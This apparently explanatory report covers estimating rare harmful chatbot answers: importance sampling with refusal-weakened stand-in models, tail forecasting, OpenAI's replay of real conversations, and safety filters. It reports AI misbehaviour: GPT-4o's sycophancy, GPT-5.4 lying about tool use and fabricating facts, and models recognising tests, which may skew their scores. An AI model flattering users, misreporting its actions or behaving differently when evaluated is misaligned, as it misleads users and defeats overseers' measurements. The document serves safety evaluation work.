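The chance that a question draws a harmful answer can depend heavily on its wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewrites weren't meant to trick the models, but the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest of the 25 rewrites.

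Drawing 10,000 answers cannot confirm a figure like 1 in 8 million, so the exact size of that jump is uncertain. A simpler check supports the overall finding. The researchers drew 100 answers to each of 100 requests, first in the original wording and then in the rewrite with the highest estimated risk. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

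The rewrites mostly kept the meaning, but one of the published examples drops the user's admission that they want to trick a shop into a refund, which makes the request look more innocent. Some of the effect may come from such changes in meaning. Even so, a tester who measures one wording very precisely knows little about how the chatbot will respond to the next person with the same problem, as the two headache descriptions in the Bean trial showed. If a tester can collect only 10,000 answers, it is usually better to ask 100 wordings 100 times each than one wording 10,000 times.

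### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every question soon becomes too expensive. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing answers from a stand-in, a version of the model that fails far more often, and then correcting for the difference. The estimated elicitation probability from $k$ answers is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{real}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{stand-in}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

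Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th answer the stand-in wrote, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. $P_{\text{real}}(x_i)$ and $P_{\text{stand-in}}(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the real model and the stand-in write exactly that answer. Each is the product of the probabilities that model assigns to the answer's tokens.

Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer to a question 1 time in 10,000, and the stand-in does so 1 time in 10. Suppose also that each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely to come from the stand-in, so each one counts as 0.001. A tester who draws 1,000 answers from the stand-in will find about 100 harmful ones, which add up to 0.1. Dividing by the number of answers drawn gives 0.0001, the real model's rate, with a typical error of about 10%. If the tester drew 1,000 answers from the real model instead, there would be a 90% chance of finding no harmful ones.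 Matching the stand-in's precision would take about 1.1 million answers from the real model.

To build their stand-ins, Angell and colleagues compared a model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gives a direction associated with refusing, and weakening the model's activity along that direction makes it refuse less. They then brought the stand-in closer to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities and letting the original take over after the first part of the answer. Tokens that the original writes need no correction, which keeps the ratios in the formula from varying too much.

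This worked less well than in the ideal example, but the estimates still matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It took only 500 answers to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates when the stand-in misses some of the ways the real model fails. Suppose the real model gives two kinds of bad answer to the user with black stools who asks whether to wait until Monday. It has a 1 in 20,000 chance of saying the painkiller has merely upset the stomach, and the same chance of blaming something the person ate. The stand-in gives the upset-stomach answer 1 time in 10 but blames food only once in a million. Among 1,000 answers from the stand-in, about 100 will mention an upset stomach, each counting as 0.0005, so the estimate will be about 1 in 20,000. That is half the true rate, and repeating the test will nearly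 always give a similar figure. In about one test in 1,000, an answer blaming food will appear and count as 50, which raises the estimate to about 5%.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why the tester can't detect this problem from the results. The stand-in hardly ever writes the answers that would reveal it, so stable ratios don't prove that the stand-in covers every kind of failure. The paper's method trains the stand-in step by step to fail more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, it doesn't need examples of the failure to start with.

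They tested it on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. In the group of events that was easiest to verify, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for the rarest events, even with training included. Precision was still modest. With 128 answers per estimate from the small model GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged across events. The largest model tested had about 2.6 billion parameters. The events were also simple enough for software to check, such as whether particular tokens appeared, whereas dangerous medical advice is harder to define and takes many more forms.

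Kim and colleagues applied the same idea to the questions instead of the answers. Their software starts with random versions of a maths problem, records which names and numbers occur in the failures, and draws those more often in the next round. It then corrects for the extra draws with the same kind of ratio. For one model and problem, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing to reach the same precision. It also revealed differences between models that ordinary scores could not show. On one problem, two models were both over 99.9% accurate, but one failed about 25 times in 100,000 and the other about 61.

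Those rates are for a majority vote among 16 answers, whereas a chatbot user normally sees one. They were also calculated as if every version of the problem were equally likely. But the method works without access to the model's internals, and it suits any question whose correct answer software can calculate. A tester could vary a child's weight and age in questions about paracetamol doses, or vary the date a court claim arrived.

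### Forecasting from hundreds of questions to many thousands

Even a perfect estimate for each test question leaves out the questions nobody tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by extrapolating from the tested questions. As people ask more questions, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise, and the researchers found that it often rises in a regular way.

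Their method has four steps. The tester first estimates the elicitation probability $p$ of every test question and converts it to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which rises with $p$ and spreads out the very small probabilities. The tester then takes the ten highest scores and, for each one, works out the share of test questions that score at least as high. Next comes a straight line through those ten points:

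$$\log(\text{share of questions scoring at least } \psi) = a\psi + b$$

Finally, the tester extends the line to forecast the riskiest of 90,000 questions. They find the score at which the share is 1 in 90,000 and convert it back to a probability with $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

We call 6 the exponent when $p$ is $10^{-6}$. The straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the exponent of the riskiest question by the same fraction. That fraction is two-thirds in the invented example below, where the line passes through two measured points instead of ten for simplicity.

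| Number of questions | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no failures. According to the forecast, a set of 100,000 questions probably includes one that fails about once in 60 tries.

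Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models from 2024. They used 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and had a model write up to 100,000 questions on each. When they used 900 questions to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, including tests of only 100 questions, that share fell to 72%. The average error across those sizes was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must have been far off.

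The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. These errors matter most because they could lead a company to release a model that is riskier than it believes. A more familiar approach, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The curve depends mainly on typical questions, which reveal little about the riskiest ones.

The same scores can also forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ different questions produces a failure when users ask each of them once. This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each question:

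$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Jones and colleagues found that the chance of getting at least one harmful answer across many questions can be high even when no single question is very risky, because many small probabilities add up. A company that removed its ten worst questions could still have most of its failures.

In most of these experiments, the researchers computed the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence instead of drawing many answers. This takes little computation, but it ignores every other way of saying the same thing, and no single sentence can represent all the answers that leave out a court deadline. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew 100 to 500 answers per question and searched each answer for a keyword. The forecasts were typically accurate to within a factor of 1.5, but they extended only to 10,000 questions.

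Angell and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could supply the probabilities with less computation. They estimated the risk for 30% of their reworded requests and used the results to predict the worst risk among the remaining 70%, with good accuracy. Because they split the rewordings at random, versions of the same request were almost certainly in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

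### When forecasts are too low

The forecast depends on the test set containing the kinds of question that cause the worst failures. Suppose one question in 50,000 concerns a medicine that the model confuses with another of a similar name. A test of 900 questions has less than a 2% chance of including such a question, while a test of 90,000 has an 83% chance. If the test included none, the line through the ten highest scores would give no sign of the confusion.

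Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user messages to ChatGPT that the collection's moderation data marks as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The typical forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Those forecasts used 44 messages each, compared with 900 for the 86% figure, so some of the difference may come from the size of the test. But more messages did not always reduce the error. In a separate analysis of one small model, the forecasts were on average too low with 1,000 messages, close with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. A company therefore can't assume that its forecasts err on the safe side. It can check them by setting aside most of its test questions, using the rest to forecast the highest risk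 among those set aside, and comparing that forecast with the highest risk it measures.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining a model so that its risks become easier to forecast. Their first attempt on the toxic messages appeared to greatly reduce both the risk and the forecast error, but the retrained models had stopped giving usable replies. Most of the replies the researchers checked consisted of asterisks. This can happen when a model is trained on a risk score, because a chatbot that answers nothing will score very well. A gentler version cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about three and left the models able to answer normally.

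### Applying the methods to a consumer chatbot

Nearly all the measured rates in this research come from tests of small open models or older Claude models, or from tests that use harmful requests or school maths. They do not measure how often a current product gives bad advice to someone who is ill or in debt. To estimate that, a company needs questions that resemble real use, as OpenAI used to estimate rates in ChatGPT.

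Steering a stand-in and computing token probabilities also both require the model's learned parameters, which a company has for its own models but a regulator or outside researcher usually does not. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only questions and answers. The software generates prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme answers, varies them slightly, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, the answers left after four rounds represent about 1 prompt in 10,000.

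Eshra and colleagues ran this method on ten open models, and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 answers. On the two commercial models, they measured excessive length, which suits the method because length increases gradually and the software can measure its progress. The court deadline is harder to search for because an answer either mentions it or leaves it out, with nothing in between to guide the search. The prompts were also artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers warn that the resulting probabilities are not estimates of real-world rates.

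An automated judge's false alarms distort the estimate more as harmful answers become rarer. Suppose 1 answer in 100,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000. Among a million answers, it will flag about 1,000 harmless ones and at most ten harmful ones. The share of answers flagged would overstate the rate of harmful answers about a hundredfold, so people have to read what the judge flags.

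Failures that the judge misses are harder to count. If experts read 3,000 unflagged answers and find nothing wrong, the rule of three still allows a missed-failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate in this example. Importance sampling helps because a stand-in that fails 1 time in 10 produces about 100 failures in every 1,000 answers, and experts can read all 1,000 instead of relying on a judge. This works only for the kinds of failure that the stand-in produces.

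All of these experiments tested one question at a time. Angell and colleagues show how to extend importance sampling to a conversation by multiplying the ratios from every reply, but they had not tried it. A simulated user would have to write the messages between replies, and the product would vary more with each turn. If the ratio for each reply could be either twice or half its typical value, the product over ten replies could be about 1,000 times larger or smaller than its typical value.

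## Checking a new model on real conversations before release

A new model can pass its maker's tests and still behave badly with the public. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for this reason in April 2025, within days of releasing it. The company has since developed a form of replay, which gives a new model real past conversations and uses its answers to forecast how often it will behave badly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

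OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's main models at the time, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company could see that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

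Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also included questions about suicide and health. The company then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences and how much they used it. No test that could block the release measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

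The only warnings came from the experienced staff OpenAI asks to talk to each new model. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, and others worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and happy users and chose to release the model, which it later said was "the wrong call".

The user trial was poorly suited to finding sycophancy. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, flattery will look like an improvement in a trial that measures approval. The update also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

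OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to change how it approves releases. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a release even when the user trial goes well. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

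A sycophancy test should catch sycophancy if it returns, but it won't catch faults that nobody has thought of. To find those, a company needs to see how the new model answers the full range of things that people ask.

### The five steps of Deployment Simulation

OpenAI calls its version of replay Deployment Simulation and announced it in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the full method, which has five steps.

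Software first removes names and other identifying details from recent conversations with the current model. The company then samples user messages from these conversations at random, keeping each conversation up to and including the sampled message. Random sampling preserves the real mix of requests, in which a question about black stools might appear among thousands about homework and recipes.

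The new model then writes the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product. Replay stops after this one answer because the original user is not there to respond. For example, the ibuprofen user can't answer if the new model asks whether they feel dizzy. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

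Next, an automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of fault that the company does not yet track or test for.

In the fourth step, the company adds any new faults to its list, finalises the instructions a judge will use to recognise each one, and counts how often each occurs. If the judge flags 20 of 200,000 answers for harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000 answers.

After the release, the company uses the same judge and instructions to assess real answers from the new model. This last step shows whether the forecasts were accurate. Ordinary safety tests seldom allow such a check because their scores don't predict a rate that anyone could verify.

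Williams and colleagues tested the method on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the three earlier models. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 kinds of fault. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about the results of a web search.

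The researchers published their hypotheses and scoring rules before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the simulation and revised their forecasts, but did so before looking at the live results. The tests on earlier models were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A company deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which faults will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's existing test, a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They examined harmful content across three releases and selected the 13 cases in which a fault's real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

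Part of that gap comes from one category, extremism, which accounts for three of the hard prompts' six misses. None of the models had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not predict a change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. The researchers also selected the 13 cases after learning how much each rate had changed. Across all 27 cases, replay was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

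Predicting the rate itself is harder. In OpenAI's summary, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault that occurs 10 times per 100,000 answers would be about 15 or 6.7. A simpler method is to assume that the new model will have the same rates as the last one. Replay was closer than this for 11 of the 20 faults in GPT-5.4, but its average score across all 20 was no better. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 answers.

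| Fault | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Replay was very useful for lies about tools, which tripled, much as forecast. It gave no warning about emotional reliance, the category for answers that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. Replay forecast a small fall in the rate of these answers, but it rose by a factor of about 2.5.

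Replay did better on faults whose rates changed a lot. It was a better guide than the previous model's rate for 8 of the 11 faults that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Nobody knows before a release which faults will change a lot, so it makes sense to compare the replay estimate with the previous model's rate and investigate when they differ widely.

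### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

The worst error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given 11.0, also too low but much closer.

An error like this could have arisen because users started asking GPT-5.4 for different things or because the simulation differed from the live product. To separate these explanations, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. The model and the requests were now the same as in live use, so any difference from the live results had to come from the simulation or from chance. They then compared the new results with GPT-5.4's answers to the older conversations to isolate the effect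 of changes in what users asked.

The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for any fault would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product's, a problem they say they have since corrected. Tool use is also hard to simulate, because a web search repeated weeks later may return different pages.

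This is fairly encouraging, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But it also means a low forecast is weak reassurance until the company has checked its simulation against a model already in use. That check takes little work, because the company already has the conversations and the real answers.

Changes in what people ask also affect fault rates. A single model's rate often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the system instructions then. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

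### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has kept using replay but has not always included the fifth step. In April, its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast harassment in 56 per 100,000 answers and described the method as experimental. In July, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family.

Most of this drop probably comes from changes to the method rather than an improvement in the model, because OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it compared the two models in the same simulation. OpenAI acknowledged that it had changed the simulation too much to fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened, and said that making such checks possible would be a priority.

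Comparing two models in the same simulation can reduce this problem. If the simulation underestimates both rates by half, their ratio is still right. OpenAI used this approach to forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and that harmful answers in the mental health category would fall by about 40%. It judged that the rise did not materially change the model's overall risk.

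When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deceptive conduct. These figures measure how well the simulation reproduces a known model. They exclude any error from users changing what they ask, so they don't give the expected error of a forecast.

### What the rates mean for users

Suppose a chatbot gives 40 million answers a day and has GPT-5.4's measured rate of 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000. The expected number is

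$$40{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{3.7}{100{,}000} = 1{,}480$$

or about 1,480 answers a day that give unsafe help with self-harm or suicide. At the same volume, the harassment rate of 63.4 would mean about 25,000 answers a day, and the fabricated facts rate of 322.3 about 129,000.

These are not estimates for ChatGPT as a whole. Williams and colleagues included only "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. In an update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI indicated that settings with the least reasoning, such as Instant, account for the vast majority of use. The study also left out:

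- users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models
- Temporary Chats, which some people may choose for their most private questions
- conversations with file attachments, such as a photo of a rash or a scanned court letter
- business accounts, OpenAI's own employees, its coding product Codex and other companies' apps that use its models

The category names can also mislead. An answer counts as a fabricated fact only if the model presents something as true when its own written reasoning indicates otherwise. A wrong filing deadline doesn't count if nothing in the model's reasoning contradicts it. None of the 20 categories specifically covers wrong medical, legal or financial advice, so the advice to wait until Monday despite black stools could easily pass.

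A company could add such a category to the method. It would need a judge that can recognise bad advice, which is harder than recognising an insult, as the disagreements over asthma and ketoacidosis showed. The company could also have doctors and debt advisers mark a sample of the replayed conversations about medicines or debts, using the kind of guide they would use for test questions.

The judge's false alarms can also inflate the measured rates of rare faults. At a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, the judge flags only about 26 of 700,000 answers, so people can check them all in an afternoon.

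### Faults too rare for replay to find

Williams and colleagues also worked out how common an unknown fault must be before an audit can be expected to find it. They assumed that the audit would notice any new fault that appeared at least 10 times in the sample. The chance that a fault with rate $\theta$ appears at least 10 times in $N$ answers is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{9} \binom{N}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{N-k}$$

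where each term in the sum is the chance of seeing the fault exactly $k$ times. With 700,000 answers and a rate of 0.00286%, the expected number is $700{,}000 \times 0.0000286 \approx 20$, and the chance of at least 10 is 99.5%. The researchers chose 99.5% because they allowed for up to ten unknown faults. Each then had a 0.5% chance of being too rare in the sample, so the chance of missing any of them was at most 5%.

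Below that rate, the chance of finding a fault drops quickly. The last column shows how many failures users would see each day if the chatbot gave 40 million answers a day.

| Rate per 100,000 answers | Expected in 700,000 | Chance of at least 10 | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.86 | 20 | 99.5% | 1,144 |
| 1.43 | 10 | 54% | 572 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.3% | 200 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | practically none | 4 |

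A fault that harms 200 people a day could therefore go unnoticed in an audit of 700,000 answers. Those were live answers that the researchers audited after GPT-5.4's release. A replay of 200,000 conversations, about as many as they had from each earlier model, would offer the same 99.5% only for faults that occur about 10 times per 100,000. OpenAI says its experiments cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Finding rarer faults takes hard prompts, deliberate attacks or the methods for estimating rare harmful answers.

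Little evidence supports the assumption that the audit notices everything that appears 10 times. The audit of GPT-5.4 found no new kind of fault. A retrospective audit of simulated GPT-5.1 answers did find calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model, but this was one fairly common fault, and the audit looked only for misconduct by the model. Twenty wrong doses scattered among 700,000 fluent answers would be much harder to spot.

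### Models that recognise tests

Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like a test. A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would with the public. OpenAI reports that such detection has already affected some test results.

To see how easy tests are to recognise, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or instructions to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people doing schoolwork or trying out the chatbot.

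A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour. They found them in 26.8% of transcripts from tests designed to tempt models into scheming, but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. They found none in the maths and coding tests.

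The tests in this comparison covered coding, maths, general questions and scheming, but not consumer health or debt advice. A medical case with a full list of blood results probably looks artificial too, unlike a short, misspelled message from a worried person. This is another reason to use real users' wording in test questions.

Newer models may be more likely to notice that a replayed conversation is a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own employees. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning referred to being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. The original conversations came from several models, so part of the difference may be that Astra is more inclined to mention tests. Another model also had to imitate the responses of software tools in these tasks, which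 gives more chances for something to look wrong than a plain conversation does.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found the same tendency in its artificial scenarios. Astra's reasoning referred to being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed. Given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Companies should report how often a model's reasoning refers to being tested next to its safety scores, so that readers can discount the scores.

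### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Regulators and researchers rarely have access to a company's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to publish what they wrote. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) sampled about 100,000 of these conversations, had recent OpenAI models write a new final answer for each, and compared the fault rates in those answers with the rates in live use.

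The public conversations worked better than their age would suggest. In Williams and colleagues' version of this experiment, estimates from them were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions from the public data about which of two models would have less of a given fault were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for a rough ranking but not for deciding a close case. Individual estimates can also be far off. In Sheahan and Carroll's results, 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

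Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error for deceptive conduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Errors were also much larger for six faults the researchers associate with tools and longer tasks. Two of these, fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, matter a great deal to someone asking about a medicine.

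WildChat also differs from current use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so they are of little use for studying harm that builds up slowly. People who knew their words would be published may have left out their most sensitive problems. A consumer regulator would learn more from a newer collection, gathered with consent from people who had asked about health, money or legal trouble.

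Public data allows comparisons between companies, which cannot share their users' conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat conversations to 15 models from four companies and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to flag any answer it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, a testing tool developed by Anthropic, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI. An outside group could test for this bias by using judges from several companies and having people check a sample.

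### Releasing a model in stages

Some faults will appear only when people start using the new model. Replaying old conversations cannot show how users will respond to its answers, what they will ask that they never asked the old model, or what happens when the software serving it develops a fault. A staged release limits the damage by giving the model to a small share of users first, and to more only if the results are acceptable.

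OpenAI completed the release of its GPT-4o update in two days, then discovered the problem over the weekend. Suppose instead that a company whose chatbot gives 40 million answers a day moves 1% of its users to a new model. A fault that occurs in one of every 200,000 answers, too rare for an audit of 700,000 answers to find reliably, would harm about two people a day instead of the 200 it would harm in a full release. After two weeks, the new model would have given 5.6 million answers, about 28 of them with the fault.

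Changes in known faults show up sooner. If the self-harm rate doubled from 3.7 to 7.4 per 100,000, the 400,000 answers on the first day would contain about 30 failures instead of 15. Chance alone typically moves a count of 15 by about four, so a company that had a judge grade every answer could see the difference within a day or two.

A new model's first users need to resemble its later users. OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) announced a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got GPT-6 Astra first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. Partners like these may be good at finding security problems, but few will ask a chatbot about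 chest pain. To learn about consumer use, a company should choose the first users at random from the public.

The trial also has to measure the right things. OpenAI gave the GPT-4o update to a small number of users before the full release, but the trial failed because it measured whether they liked the model. A better trial would run the judge from the replay on the users' conversations, have experts read a sample, and set in advance the rates of bad answers that would stop the release. The company should also keep the old model ready to take over, because OpenAI needed about a day to restore an earlier version even though it was available.

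How long each stage of a release should last depends on the fault being checked for. Abusive messages can appear on the first day, but a person may take weeks to become dependent on a chatbot, and a missed court deadline may be discovered only when the judgment arrives. A company that widens a release every two days will not see the slower problems in time, so it should keep some users on the old model for longer and compare them with users on the new one.

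## Setting up safety filters and understanding what they miss

A staged release limits how many people a fault reaches but cannot stop an individual bad answer, so companies rely on safety filters for that. How much a filter stops depends on what its makers trained it to recognise, where the company sets the threshold, and how rare the harm is.

### Building a filter

A filter starts with a list of harm categories and a written definition of each. The definitions have to settle borderline cases, such as whether "self-harm" includes a diet of 500 calories a day.

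People then label example texts as harmful or harmless under each definition. The examples should include harmless texts that resemble harmful ones, such as an answer telling a parent how to recognise a paracetamol overdose. Without them, the filter may learn to treat the word "overdose" by itself as a sign of harm.

The filter turns each new text into a score. Many filters are language models that process the text and output a verdict on whether it breaks a rule. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a filter adapted to a local language setting, takes the score from the probability of the first token in that verdict. If the filter gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.83, the text scores 0.83. The company then picks a threshold using labelled examples that were not used to build the filter.

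A small set of labelled examples can be enough to build a useful filter. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, built one from 100 labelled conversations. Their software wrote 23 initial rules, tested them on simulated conversations, and counted the misses and false alarms. It broadened rules that had missed something, tightened those that had flagged harmless text, and kept a change only if the overall result was at least as good. It ended with six rules. On 652 new conversations, the filter had a recall of 93%, compared with 32% for a list of keywords and 50% for Llama Guard, a filter made by Meta. But the test conversations came from the same collection and subject area as the examples, which favoured the new filter.

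### The filters in the Gemini API

Google's *Safety settings* describes the filters in the Gemini API, which lets other companies build Gemini into their own products. Developers choose among four settings for each of five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and prompts designed to get around the filters.

| Setting | What the filter blocks |
|---|---|
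| Off | nothing |
| Block few | content with a high probability of being unsafe |
| Block some | medium or high probability |
| Block most | low, medium or high probability |

For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the adjustable safety filters are off by default. Google says the model's own safety makes them unnecessary for most uses. Separate protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, always apply. A small firm that builds a debt-advice chatbot on Gemini and leaves the settings alone therefore runs it with the harassment filter off. Only the model's safety training and the built-in protections would be there to prevent a message like the one Vidhay Reddy received.

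When a filter blocks something, the developer's software receives an error instead of the text, so the developer has to decide what the user sees. Someone who has just written about suicide might see a crisis line number or the message "something went wrong".

These settings belong to the developer service. They do not show how Google has set the filters in the Gemini app that the public uses.

### Why most blocked answers are harmless

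Suppose 10 of every 100,000 answers are harmful, and a filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It blocks 9 of the harmful answers and misses 1. It also blocks 1% of the 99,990 harmless answers, or about 1,000, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocked answers are harmful.

The share of blocked texts that really are harmful is the filter's precision. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

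$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

In the example, the share of blocked answers that are harmful is 0.00009 divided by about 0.0101, or 0.9%. For half of the blocked answers to be harmful at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000.

The table compares three invented settings of one filter, from a high threshold to a low one, with average results per 100,000 answers.

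| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 0.1% | 7 | 3 | 100 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Strict | 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5,000 |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting blocks 450 more harmless answers for each additional harmful one caught, and moving from the middle to the strict setting blocks 8,000 more. At 40 million answers a day, the middle setting would catch 3,600 harmful answers, miss 400 and block about 400,000 harmless ones.

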